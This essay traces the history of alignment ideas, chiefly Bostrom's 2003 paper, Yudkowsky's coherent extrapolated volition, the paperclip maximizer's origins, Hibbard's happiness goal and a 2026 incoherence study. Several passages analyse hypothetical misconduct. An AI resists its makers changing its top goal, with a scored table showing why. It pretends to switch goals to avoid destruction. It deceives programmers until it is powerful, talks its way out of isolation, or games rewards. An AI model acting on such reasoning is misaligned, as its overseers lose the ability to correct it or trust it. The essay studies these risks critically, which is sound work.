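- It might arrive suddenly, perhaps days after the first AI of roughly human ability.

The last of these has little support. Bostrom writes only that reaching human-level AI looks much harder than going on from there. In 1998 he had described how faster processors could take such an AI further. If processors double in speed every eighteen months, a human-level AI will think twice as fast after eighteen months, even if nobody improves its program. At that rate it would take fifteen years to become a thousand times faster. For the change to take days, the machine would have to improve its own software very quickly, and Bostrom gives no reason to expect this beyond its ability to rewrite its source code.

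The other three differences concern a superintelligence's character. A general superintelligence could make its own plans, so people should think of it as an agent and not merely a tool. It need not have human motives. Humans are "rarely willing slaves", but a superintelligence could have serving humanity as its supergoal and no wish to be free, or it could have a completely arbitrary goal. Finally, its mind might work so differently from a human's that it would avoid common human errors and make others that "not even the most hapless human would make".

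The point about motives matters most to the rest of the essay. If a machine's motives can be almost anything, its designers have to give it good ones. People also can't draw on their long experience of dealing with powerful humans, as they could if every powerful machine had roughly human motives.

### Better moral thinking

Bostrom expects a superintelligence to surpass people at ethics only to the extent that ethics is "a cognitive pursuit". He means that if reasoning and evidence can lead to a correct answer to a moral question, a better reasoner is more likely to find it. He does not say how many moral questions are like this. Some clearly depend on facts, such as whether a policy will relieve a famine or whether a fish feels pain, and even someone who rejects moral truth can agree that a superintelligence would help with those.

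*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a superintelligence would escape the biases that distort human moral judgement and would also exceed humans in "moral intentionality", since humans often intend to do right and then give in to a competing desire. The point about biases is reasonable, but greater intelligence does not imply better moral intentions. A machine with no competing desires might have no moral intentions either. The paper also treats an AI ethics that humans cannot understand as a significant sign that superintelligence has arrived, but people who cannot follow a machine's moral reasoning cannot tell whether it is correct.

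### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

Bostrom insists that the makers of a superintelligence must get its goal right first, even if it could work out what is right better than they could. He says that being able to leave decisions to the machine is no excuse for being "complacent" about how they build it. He had given the reason in December 1998, when he told Yudkowsky that a superintelligence might understand what people mean by "good" and not care.

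A financial adviser may know which investment would suit a client but sell her another because it pays him a higher commission. Teaching him more about finance would not help her, and it might make him better at hiding what he was doing.

Bostrom thinks the first superintelligence might have no rivals and be able to defeat any attempt to interfere with its top goal, so its makers might get no second chance to set that goal. He adds that it might persuade people to release it from an isolated computer. The "preliminary experimental evidence" he cites for this is a single web page about informal role-play in which a human played the AI, which is very weak evidence about what a machine could do.

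In 2012 Bostrom argued at more length that knowledge and motive can be separate. David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire would support this, but Bostrom does not rely on it. He argues that even if some moral beliefs do motivate, a strong enough desire for something else could override them, or a machine could be extremely intelligent without ever forming such beliefs. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit calls this preference irrational, but the man could still plan brilliantly around it.

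According to a strong version of moral internalism, nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being motivated to do it. If that is right, and there are objective moral truths that a superintelligence would know, it seems that the superintelligence would have to be moral. The philosopher Leonard Dung takes this argument seriously in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* because its premises are fairly popular. In a 2020 survey, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent towards internalism.

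Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction of how anyone will behave. Internalists accept that a professor of ethics might argue superbly about right and wrong without being motivated by the conclusions, but they deny that such a person is making genuine moral judgements. A machine that declares killing wrong and then kills everyone would likewise be insincere, which Dung calls "not comforting". If internalists are right, Bostrom should perhaps have written that an indifferent superintelligence could predict the results of good moral thinking, not that it could do the thinking, but the danger would be the same.

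The philosopher Peter Railton raises an objection that is harder to dismiss. He suggests that learning to respond to the morally relevant features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other, so highly capable machines would tend to acquire both abilities. Dung replies that this concerns a machine's abilities and not its final goals. He points to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to get as much as possible of whatever reward its designers specify. Programs trained this way can become very good at collecting almost any reward. Some trained on video games, for example, go round in circles gathering points instead of playing the game as intended. But Dung concedes that nobody knows whether just any reward could produce the ability to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks. Bostrom's distinction therefore holds as a claim about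 what is possible, which is enough reason for designers to be careful, but it is less certain as a forecast of the machines people will build.

*Against Coercion* (2026) states that recognising an obligation is "fundamentally different from being necessitated" to act on it. It later overlooks this distinction when it concludes that, if AIs are agents and moral truth is objective, an AI will depart from human values only where those values differ from the objective ones. This would follow only if the AI acted on every moral truth it recognised.

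The distinction now matters to companies that train AI. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values the company wants its Claude models to have. In passages reproduced in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the company says it is less interested in Claude's "ethical theorizing" than in its ethical practice. It also says it puts safety first mainly because it worries its attempt to instil good enough values will fail.

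### Asking what people would have wanted

Bostrom suggests delegating judgments to a superintelligence to make use of its moral ability. If people do not know how to evaluate possible outcomes, they can ask it to estimate how they would have evaluated them if they had been more intelligent, had better memories, and had thought carefully for a very long time. If they are unsure how to word a request, they can ask it to work out what they really intend.

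This replaces the question of which future is objectively best with the question of what a particular group of people would prefer after long reflection. Philosophers disagree about whether the first question has an answer. The second probably does, because it is about those people, and a machine that understood them well could estimate the answer even if there were no moral truths. Bostrom therefore does not have to decide how far ethics is a cognitive pursuit.

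In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) used a similar idea, the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it, given perfect acquaintance with it and the clearest possible thinking. He used the theory to argue that people may already have reason to value kinds of posthuman life that they cannot yet appreciate. "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" does not cite Lewis, but it gives the machine much the same test to carry out.

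The two kinds of delegation can conflict. Suppose a father asks the machine to make sure his son joins the family firm. His intention is clear, but after years of reflection he might realise that he only wanted to see more of his son, and withdraw the request. A machine that followed his intention would push the son into the firm, while one that followed his considered judgement would not. Bostrom does not say which should take priority.

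Delegation also cannot give the machine its original motive, a difficulty Bostrom had already encountered in his 1999 exchange with Brown. A machine with a different motive could make the same estimate of what people would approve of and use it to manipulate them.

The makers still have less to do, because they need not write down everything people value if they can give the machine the goal of finding out and being guided by what it finds. This resolves the essay's apparent contradiction. A superintelligence could do nearly all the moral thinking, but its makers must ensure that it cares about the conclusions.

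### Coherent extrapolated volition

A year later, Yudkowsky (2004) made this kind of delegation the AI's starting purpose in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. In his first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but ignore what Yudkowsky calls his "volition", which is what he would choose if he knew better. In a harder case, Fred decides to murder Steve and sincerely gives a noble reason. An AI that could examine his mind might find that he is acting out of hatred, and that he would be horrified by the plan if he became the person he hopes to be. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

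Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should work out the volition of all humanity, meaning "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more the people we wished to be and had grown up further together. Bostrom had written of how "we" would evaluate things, as if everybody would agree after enough thought. Yudkowsky expected disagreement and wanted the AI to act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohered. Coherence did not require a majority, since ten per cent of humanity with a strong, clear preference might outweigh 60 per cent with a weak, confused one. He also thought it should take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If the wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

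The result would be only a first step, because humanity's extrapolated volition could replace the whole system with something else. Yudkowsky admitted that this might go badly. For example, if 80 per cent of people were still selfish after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. He refused to write in a list of rights to prevent this, because he guessed that he would get at least three out of ten wrong. He considered appointing a "Last Judge" who could approve or reject the predicted outcome but not change it.

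It is hard to tell whether Bostrom influenced the proposal. The 2001 manuscript already had an AI that respected people's volition, and Yudkowsky says he started thinking about such models when he read Egan's *Diaspora*. Bostrom's version appeared in print first, but it is only one sentence long.

Yudkowsky was also clearer than Bostrom about what extrapolated volition leaves unsolved. He divided the problem into keeping an AI's target stable while it rewrites itself, choosing something good for it to do, and designing a target that does not "automatically wipe out the human species". Extrapolated volition addresses the second part, and he thought the third was the hardest. An AI trained to make humans smile, for example, might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Bostrom covers all this by recommending that the designers of a superintelligence "endow it with philanthropic values".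 Yudkowsky's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* is more cautious and recommends the proposal only to people who are "extremely confident" that they can align an AI on complicated targets.

A more direct alternative would be to tell the machine to do whatever is morally right. According to a blog's 2020 notes on *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered this in that 2014 book, with the condition that the machine should fall back on extrapolated volition or shut itself down if it could not find suitable moral truths. Under the theory in Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, doing what is right is the same as following our extrapolated volition, because "right" means what we would arrive at by extrapolating our present way of deciding. If that theory is wrong, the two could differ greatly. People might still favour their own species after any amount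 of reflection, and a machine that did what was objectively right might not.

### Who should benefit

Bostrom leaves open exactly how to define friendliness, but he thinks every human being, and probably many animals too, should receive a substantial share of the benefits the machine provides. If those benefits are vast enough, even a tiny share would guarantee "a very long and very good life", so he thinks the exact division may matter less than making sure that everybody gets a share.

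This is persuasive for health and long life, where having enough is what matters. It is less persuasive for political power, because a person with only a tiny share is at the mercy of others. It also depends on how many people share the resources. Resources that would give each of six billion people a million times what they need would give six quadrillion people just enough, and Bostrom had already pointed out that artificial minds would cost almost nothing to copy. The essay mentions only creatures on Earth as beneficiaries, but Bostrom's *Transhumanist Values* includes artificial intellects among those whose well-being counts. If sentient copies count equally, each share will shrink unless somebody limits the copying.

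Bostrom warns that the makers of a superintelligence might build it to serve only themselves or those who commission it. By his own reasoning, they would gain little from this, since even a tiny share of the benefits would give them very long and good lives. But they might want to rule over others, or fear that a competitor would take everything first. Bostrom says people must guard against this risk, but he doesn't say who should do so or how.

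Yudkowsky tried to persuade the programmers who would build a superintelligence. He imagined competent al-Qaeda programmers who feared ruining the future, and asked what advice he would give them. They would ignore advice to adopt his values, just as he would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an. The best general advice he could find was to extrapolate everybody's wishes, so he resolved to follow it himself. He wrote that programmers were "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no larger vote than anyone else. The argument works only on people who are willing to doubt themselves, and Yudkowsky did not expect it to persuade someone who simply wanted to own the world.

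Bostrom and Yudkowsky also differed on how the machine should treat animals. Bostrom would probably have it benefit many of them from the start. Yudkowsky would begin with the wishes of living humans and use those to determine whether the machine should also benefit chimpanzees. His method gives the programmers less influence, but it leaves the chimpanzees dependent on human goodwill.

The position of an AI's makers is still an issue. Rozenshtein's *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (2026) notes that Claude's constitution gives final authority to Anthropic's official decision-making processes and ranks the company above the businesses that deploy Claude, which rank above ordinary users. Bostrom warned about makers being the only beneficiaries, which is different from their having the final say. But the more authority a company has over an AI, the more everyone else depends on the company's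 intentions.

### A false utopia

Well-meaning makers could also fail. Bostrom's crude example is the paperclip machine. In his subtler one, the machine creates a world that we "might now judge as desirable" but that is actually a false utopia, in which people have irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing. This outcome fits the class of disasters he had called shrieks the year before. He had listed "flawed superintelligence" among them but given no example.

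Bostrom does not describe a false utopia, but Yudkowsky mentions one from the story "With Folded Hands", in which robots protect people from every danger and distress and take away their liberty. He explains the robots' failure by supposing that human values have 245 components. If programmers gave an AI rough versions of only the first ten, it would disregard the other 235 wherever they conflicted with those ten.

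People would have trouble recognising a false utopia in advance because, as Bostrom describes it, it might look good to them now. Its inhabitants' approval would prove little, since he expects a superintelligence to have fine control over human moods and motives. Disgust is not a reliable guide either. Yudkowsky thought that even the best future would contain something that would horrify people today, just as the interracial marriages of 2000 would have disgusted many Americans of 1800, including most abolitionists.

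Bostrom's own picture of a good outcome shows how hard it is to judge which outcomes are good. He imagines a "highly appealing experiential world" in which people devote themselves to joyful games, relationships, personal growth and living closer to their ideals. Some readers would find this delightful, while others would suspect that people in such a world had nothing important left to do. Long reflection might settle which of them is right, so delegating the question to a superintelligence could help, but a machine that simply gave people what they currently asked for would not.

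### From the lists to a conference volume

"Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" is more formal than Bostrom's earlier arguments on the Extropians list about hideous programming mistakes, RatioBot and *Duke Nukem*. It has an abstract, ten references and keywords that include "global security" and "cost-benefit analysis". Bostrom weighs the benefits of superintelligence against its risks and ends with advice on how soon to build it. He uses no formulas, and his only design advice is to give the machine an explicit top goal, which he thought would keep it friendly. The essay doesn't explain how to build such a machine, but a footnote cites Yudkowsky's manuscript on the subject.

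Bostrom also changes the vocabulary. In the manuscript, "friendliness" was a technical term backed by a theory of design. Bostrom keeps the word but explains it as "philanthropic values", and later writes of "the supergoal of philanthropy". This is easier for an outsider to understand, and it sets a higher standard for the machine than he had in 1998, when he discussed whether programmers could guarantee obedience "or at least non-harmfulness". But a philanthropist may give people what he thinks is good for them without asking. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would mostly do as people asked and would suspect that its own goals were wrong. Bostrom's passage on delegation preserves some of this, but as a service people could ask for, not as part of the top goal.

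Yudkowsky thought that arguing about what a friendly AI should do was easy and distracted from the technical work. In 2004 he announced that members of SL4 who wanted to speculate about what humanity's extrapolated volition would choose had to donate to his institute first. A donation of $10 allowed them to argue for 48 hours, and $1,000 allowed them to argue until the Singularity.

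## 2003: Where the paperclip example came from and what it was meant to show

Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* mentions paperclips twice, once to show what goal a machine could have and once to show what a programming mistake could lead to. The second claim rests on many more assumptions. Bostrom did not write the factory story people often retell, in which someone orders an AI to make paperclips and it turns the universe into them.

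### A goal a machine could have

Bostrom first mentions paperclips while arguing that artificial minds need not have human motives. He writes that a superintelligence could have a "completely arbitrary" sole goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to change it. He describes no harm to anyone in this passage and does not say who would build such a machine or why. His argument needs only the premise that skill at reaching goals does not restrict which goals a mind can have, so one workable design would prove him right. His claim that the machine would resist change also requires that an agent with a goal will want to keep it, which he argues for later in the essay.

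Yudkowsky defended the same claim in an interview with the podcaster Sam Harris, published as MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018). He imagined a being from another dimension offering humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip. People would find ways to make enormous numbers of them while still growing food and doing research. Yudkowsky argued that a machine whose ultimate goal was more paperclips could follow the same plans. It would only have to keep working out which policy leads to the most paperclips, which is a factual question, and then carry out that policy.

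The thought experiment makes it plausible that good plans for making paperclips exist and that intelligent beings can find them. It is less convincing about a mind that cares only about paperclips, because the people in the story are also curious and ambitious for other reasons. Yudkowsky could reply that curiosity is a convergent subgoal, so the machine would develop a substitute. He also limited his claim, telling Harris that humans might change their values as they became smarter but that a paperclip maximizer is not that sort of agent. Which sort people are likely to build is a separate question.

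*Paperclip maximizer*, a later definition by Yudkowsky, makes the machine's utility proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. Bostrom's machine has the goal of manufacturing paperclips, so it might melt down old ones for wire, whereas Yudkowsky's would guard them. Neither machine would ever have enough paperclips. If all paperclips lasted equally long, Yudkowsky's machine would give up a guaranteed million for any chance of a billion greater than one in a thousand.

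### A mistake by well-meaning programmers

Bostrom returns to paperclips when he discusses how the makers of a superintelligence might fail to make it philanthropic. In his example, a well-meaning team builds a superintelligence but makes "a big mistake in designing its goal system", so its top goal is making paperclips. It then converts the Earth, and then more and more of space, into "paperclip manufacturing facilities".

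For this to happen, the programmers must overlook the mistake until it is too late to correct. The machine must have a goal with no upper limit and no other goal that would protect people. It must also be too powerful for anyone to stop, and it must keep its goal as it grows. Elsewhere in the essay, Bostrom gives reasons to expect a machine to be that powerful and to keep its goal, but he claims only that the mistake could happen.

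Paperclips are easier to follow than the mathematical problem Bostrom had used the year before. Readers of the earlier example had to see why a mathematician would need a solar system's worth of matter, whereas making more paperclips obviously takes more matter. A proof can also be finished, and somebody might want it, unlike an endless supply of paperclips. But the programmers' error is harder to understand in the new example. In 2002 Bostrom had explained that they might mistakenly promote a subgoal to a supergoal. In 2003 he doesn't explain how people who were trying to build a philanthropist got a paperclip maker. The factory story supplies an explanation by having someone give the machine a foolish order.

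### Who thought of it first

The earliest surviving public mention of the paperclip example is in a message Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians list on 11 March 2003. He wrote that he would be less disturbed by hostile AIs if he expected them to have any of the qualities under discussion other than "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He did not explain the paperclips or present them as a new idea.

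Bostrom's essay appeared in the proceedings of a conference held in Baden-Baden, Germany, from 28 July to 2 August. Archived copies show that he added the essay to his homepage between 29 July and 5 August. He describes the web version as a slightly revised form of the printed paper.

Yudkowsky's message therefore predates the conference by about twenty weeks, but this does not show that Yudkowsky had the idea first. Speakers usually submit conference papers months in advance, and Bostrom may have written his before March. Bostrom's reference list gives 2003 as the date of Yudkowsky's 2001 manuscript, which suggests that Bostrom was still working on the references in 2003, but he could have done so before or after March.

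Bostrom cites Yudkowsky in the essay for other things but credits nobody for the paperclip example. In 2002 he had cited Yudkowsky's manuscript beside the example he took from it, so he might have done the same here if he had knowingly borrowed again. This is weak evidence, because people often forget where they heard a passing remark or don't think it needs a citation.

When Harris asked who had invented the example, Yudkowsky answered, "As far as I know, it's me", but added that it could still be Bostrom. He said that somebody had searched the archive of the mailing list where the idea probably began, and that if it did begin there, he was the first to say "paperclips". In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find his original message. He remembered it as describing a loss of control over an AI's goals that ended with molecules shaped like paperclips. The message of March 2003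 is much less specific.

Searches of the Extropians and SL4 archives have found nothing earlier, and there is no public sign that anyone has collected the reward. The first known discussion of a paperclip maximizer on SL4 dates from June 2004, when members already treated the idea as familiar. An older message may have been private or may be missing from the archives, or Yudkowsky may be combining several memories.

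LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded in 2009, has changed whom it credits with the example. An old version of its reference page *Paperclip maximizer* reads "First described by Bostrom (2003)". LessWrong's editors later attributed the idea to conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky in about 2003, and then to Yudkowsky's message on the Extropians list. They gave no evidence for the conversations. The page still quotes Bostrom's phrase about manufacturing facilities, now without his name.

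Bostrom was the first to use the example in an academic publication, and his is the earliest surviving account of what such a machine would do to the Earth. These records don't show whether either man got the idea from the other. They had known each other's work since 1998 and might have discussed it, but each could also have chosen paperclips independently when looking for a pointless object.

### A goal that nobody chose

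In the interview with Harris, Yudkowsky also complained that people had distorted the example. He said he had been worried about an AI with "a randomly rolled utility function" whose maximum happened to be a tiny molecular shape resembling a paperclip. He thought nobody at Google would be foolish enough to build a superintelligence and tell it to make paperclips. In his view, the difficulty was giving an AI any particular goal and making it keep that goal, and an AI whose makers failed at this would end up pursuing something more or less random.

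By April 2023 the LessWrong page described a "squiggle maximizer" instead, so that readers would stop thinking of actual paperclips. A historical note in LessWrong's *squiggle maximizer formerly paperclip maximizer* explains the change by distinguishing two kinds of alignment failure. In an *outer* alignment failure, people give the machine the wrong goal, while in an *inner* one, they aim at one goal but the machine develops a different one internally.

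Suppose a company trains a cleaning robot by rewarding it whenever a camera detects no dirt, and the robot learns to cover the camera. This is an outer failure: the company rewarded the wrong thing, and a better description of the goal would have prevented it. Now suppose the company rewards floors that really are clean, but every clean floor in the training building happens to be shiny. The robot may learn to aim for shininess, and varnish a customer's carpet instead of cleaning it. This is an inner failure, because the company never chose shininess as a goal, so describing the goal better would not prevent it.

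Bostrom's passage fits the outer reading better. He recommends building a superintelligence with an explicit top goal and ends the paragraph by warning that we should be careful what we wish for "because we might get it". But the phrase "a big mistake in designing its goal system" could also cover a design that fails to produce the goal its makers intended. Since his programmers mean well, they presumably didn't ask for paperclips. LessWrong's note is probably right that many readers imagined an explicit instruction, but Bostrom never mentions one.

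Yudkowsky's message of March 2003 does not support his later reading either, because he does not say in it how the AI got its goal. He was concerned that a hostile AI might have nothing about it worth valuing. This fits something else he told Harris, that he first used paperclips to answer somebody who thought people should not stand in the way of minds greater than their own. Elsewhere in the thread, his example of a hostile AI was AIXI-tl, a mathematical design for a general problem-solver by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Its goal is not random, because Hutter defined it to maximise a reward signal.

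In an exchange with the AI developer Ben Goertzel at about the same time, Yudkowsky came closer to the idea of a random goal. He argued that morality depends on a long, intricate piece of information in human minds, and that no AI would acquire it by accident. He also imagined an AI that appears to learn good behaviour until it is clever enough to deceive its programmer, and a year later has turned the solar system into computers. But the programmer had deliberately made the AI selfish because of a mistaken theory of morality, so this was an outer failure.

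### Hibbard's happiness goal

The closest thing to a squiggle in Yudkowsky's 2003 messages comes from an argument about regulation. On 9 May Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, sent his *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) to SL4 and another mailing list. He argued that the Singularity Institute (SIAI) had overlooked politics. He expected the most powerful AIs to belong to corporations that wanted profits and governments that wanted military and political power. He thought only a strong public movement, acting through elected governments, could force these owners to build AIs that protected everybody. He also objected that the guidelines left words such as "good", "valid" and "mistaken" undefined, so a rich organisation could define them to suit itself.

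Yudkowsky replied within hours that few people want to destroy the world, and that "The problem is people doing it by accident." He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could give it a fair set, and that people without that knowledge were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He conceded the point about definitions. His manuscript was incomplete, and he agreed that his lack of a full specification was alarming. He said he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood the subject well enough to have written them.

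He also found it hard to believe that anyone who had mastered building a friendly AI would use it for something "so small and mean" as profit or power. By then he no longer believed that a brilliant machine must be good, but he assumed something similar about brilliant programmers. Hibbard had the stronger argument, because a designer can understand exactly how to build an AI that serves everyone and still take a salary to build one that serves his employer.

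Goertzel suggested that Yudkowsky and Hibbard's real disagreement was about speed. Yudkowsky was worried about AIs that could improve themselves very fast, and said he might leave other powerful programs to ordinary politics. Hibbard expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and anything like a Singularity, which would give voters time to become alarmed and politicians time to act. He thought a ban was impossible and put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation "close to 1.0", though he did not derive the figure.

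Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the odds. He said that no previous advocate of regulating AI had met this challenge. Hibbard answered on 29 May, admitting that he had no experience of politics or law enforcement. His draft rule required any machine that learned and ran faster than a set limit to have "human happiness" as its only initial value. He guessed at a limit of 10^15 operations a second, which a single advanced AI chip now reaches. Experts on human behaviour would train a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and the AI would learn to produce what this program recognised.

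Hibbard proposed detailed enforcement measures. Fast chips would stop working in large clusters unless the owners had an inspection certificate. Police would cultivate informers among outlaw programmers, who could be bribed and would quarrel with each other. A government project on the scale of the wartime atomic bomb programme would draw the best designers away from illegal work, and treaties would set up international inspectors. He also listed events that could ruin the plan, including Saddam Hussein buying a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hiring AI designers in a remote part of Kazakhstan.

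Yudkowsky criticized the goal itself in a message that Hibbard quoted. He wrote that a drug could satisfy it, and so could "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy faces. The goal would seem to work as long as the AI was too weak to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose a fight.

Hibbard replied that only a stupid machine would do this. An intelligent one would build a model of the world and learn that people are happy when they have loving families, enough food, freedom and meaningful work. A baby's simple responses to warmth, milk and smiles grow into love for its mother. Hibbard wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with "a doll and a tape recording".

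This reply does not fix the problem with his rule. Hibbard would refuse the tape recording because he cares about his wife as well as the sound. A machine that cared only about the sound would have no reason to refuse it, and a better model of the world would help the machine find the easiest way to produce more of the sound. Four days earlier, Hibbard had written that "Values and intelligence are independent." He meant that a simple value can motivate a mind of unlimited intelligence, but it also follows that a mind will not improve its values just by becoming more intelligent.

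Hibbard made a stronger argument when he pointed out that Yudkowsky's objection would apply to any goal defined by things a machine can observe. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that understood moral improvement as people do, but he could not yet say how to build one, whereas Hibbard's rule was at least specific enough for someone to find its flaw.

Like the later squiggles, the mannequins are tiny, worthless and ideal by the standard the machine has learned. They partly fit the outer reading, because part of the error was in the goal Hibbard specified, happy faces. They also partly fit the inner reading, because his recogniser would learn from examples and nobody would decide which object it should score highest. So Yudkowsky was already worried in May 2003 about training that leads to a goal its makers would not recognise, but he does not connect that worry to paperclips in the surviving messages.

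The argument continued for years. Yudkowsky criticised the proposal in a draft chapter, asking whether such an AI would fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. Hibbard (2006) complained that Yudkowsky had placed his proposal next to a failed army experiment with neural networks. Hibbard had never proposed using networks like the army's.

### Wrong goals or incoherence

On either reading, a paperclip maximizer is very consistent. It has one goal, and everything it does serves that goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether current models fail in this way. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least thirty, and split the error into two parts:

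error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. It ranges from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its error comes entirely from scatter.

Suppose a multiple-choice question has four options, and A is correct. Under squared error, one of several measures Hägele and colleagues tried, three imaginary models would score as follows.

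| Answers over many attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A half the time, B half the time | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A half the time, otherwise B, C or D equally often | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The last two models are right equally often, but the one whose wrong answers vary is more incoherent. A model with a fixed wrong aim should look more like the one that always answers B.

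Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The tasks included hard science questions, repairs to real software, and questions about behaviour that might make an advanced AI dangerous. In every setting, the models became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. This is partly because harder questions need more reasoning. But the pattern also held when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, even though both were about equally accurate.

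Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they tended to be less coherent, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They think this makes research on badly specified goals relatively more important, so their results give no reason to dismiss Bostrom's concern that well-meaning programmers could give a superintelligence the wrong goal.

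The experiments show more about how models make mistakes than about what goals they have. A model that always chooses B may simply have learned a false fact. A model with a bad goal might pursue it differently each time, as a good chess player varies her openings, and would look incoherent in a test that compared only its actions. The researchers also let models answer the questions about dangerous behaviour in their own words, but they could measure only the variance of those answers, because the questions had no correct answer from which to calculate bias.

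Incoherence is also the share of the error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when both bias and variance fall. If a larger model cuts bias² from 0.30 to 0.05 and variance from 0.30 to 0.15, its incoherence rises from 0.50 to 0.75. The models in the study are also well behind the best ones of late 2026.

Engineers can remove some of the scatter. Hägele and colleagues found that models became less incoherent when they had a larger reasoning budget, or when the researchers combined several attempts into one answer. Averaging does not remove a mistake that every attempt shares, so a company that made its AI more reliable in this way would leave any consistent wrong aim in place, and the AI would pursue that aim more steadily.

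## The claim that a friendly superintelligence stays friendly, 2001 to 2026

Even if the makers of a superintelligence manage to give it a philanthropic goal, they need some assurance that it will keep the goal once it can rewrite itself. Bostrom offers that assurance in a single paragraph of *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and calls the point "elementary". If a friend set out to turn himself into someone who wanted to hurt you, Bostrom writes, he would not be your friend, because a person who really cares about you also wants to go on caring. The argument has three steps:

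1. An agent judges its options by how well they would serve the goals it has now.
2. If its top goal is X, turning itself into an agent that wants Y instead would usually make X less likely.
3. A rational agent will therefore not choose to make the change.

On the Extropians list in 1999, Bostrom had treated this as true by definition. The 2003 version gives a reason, which fits in one line. An agent whose top goal is X will keep it if

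(expected value, judged by X, of keeping X) > (expected value, judged by X, of switching to Y).

Suppose a machine's top goal is to make people live as long as possible, and it has started to ban wine and mountaineering. Its makers want to replace this goal with helping people live as they choose. The results might look like this, with invented scores out of 100.

| What the machine does | Judged by long life | Judged by free choice |
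|---|---|---|
| Keeps the long-life goal | 90 | 20 |
| Switches to the free-choice goal | 60 | 90 |

The machine compares 90 with 60 and does not switch. It would make the same choice even if it knew its makers had meant it to care about the other column from the start.

Bostrom writes that changing one's top goal is "generally" irrational, which leaves room for exceptions. Yudkowsky had already described one in 2001, when he wrote that an AI might rationally change its goals if somebody would otherwise destroy it. If being destroyed would reduce the long-life score to 40 and switching goals would give 60, the AI would do better to switch. But Yudkowsky added that it would do better still to pretend to switch, if it thought it could get away with it, because it would then get the full 90.

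Bostrom also claims only that a friendly machine will not "deliberately" rid itself of its friendliness. The machine could still lose it by accident. If each rewrite of its code had a one-in-a-thousand chance of damaging the goal unnoticed, the goal would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand rewrites.

### Humans exempted, paperclips included

Yudkowsky had pointed out in 1999 that people change what they live for. Bostrom now accepts this and exempts humans from the argument. He writes that humans have a "complicated evolved mental ecology" of drives, plans and ideals that compete and vary with a person's state. Often nobody can identify a person's top goal, and there may not be one. But a superintelligence could have an explicit goal structure with a clearly identified top goal, and the argument would then apply to it. Bostrom calls this a good reason to build one that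 way.

The paragraph is therefore partly advice. Its prediction that a machine will keep its goal applies only if the machine's makers follow a particular design. Companies that train neural networks do not write a top goal into them in this way, so the argument does not directly apply to their systems.

In giving this advice, Bostrom does not consider that an explicit top goal makes a bad choice permanent as well as protecting a good one. None of the three steps depends on the goal being friendly, so they apply equally to his paperclip machine. The makers also have to adopt the design before they know whether they have chosen well.

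### Goals as guesses

*Creating Friendly AI*, the manuscript Bostrom cites, contains almost the same argument, but Yudkowsky presents it as a fault that designers should prevent. In his example, programmers want to delete one of an AI's three supergoals. The AI stops them, because otherwise its future self would work for only two of the three things it now wants. Yudkowsky called such an AI "too stable", so preserving the current supergoals was one of the convergent subgoals he wanted to avoid.

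An AI does not defend a subgoal against new evidence, because the subgoal is only a belief about what will work. It can even approve, in advance, a rule to drop the subgoal if evidence shows it won't work. Yudkowsky's remedy was to have the AI treat its supergoals the same way, as guesses about something outside itself that its programmers understood better than it did. He called this "external reference semantics".

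A son sent out with his mother's shopping list for a dinner party illustrates the difference. If he only wants to have bought everything on the list, whatever is on it, he can cross out every item and go home. If he is determined to buy exactly what she wrote down, he will bring walnuts even after she rings to say a guest is allergic to them. If he wants what the dinner needs, and takes the list as her best description of that, he will listen to her and not buy the walnuts.

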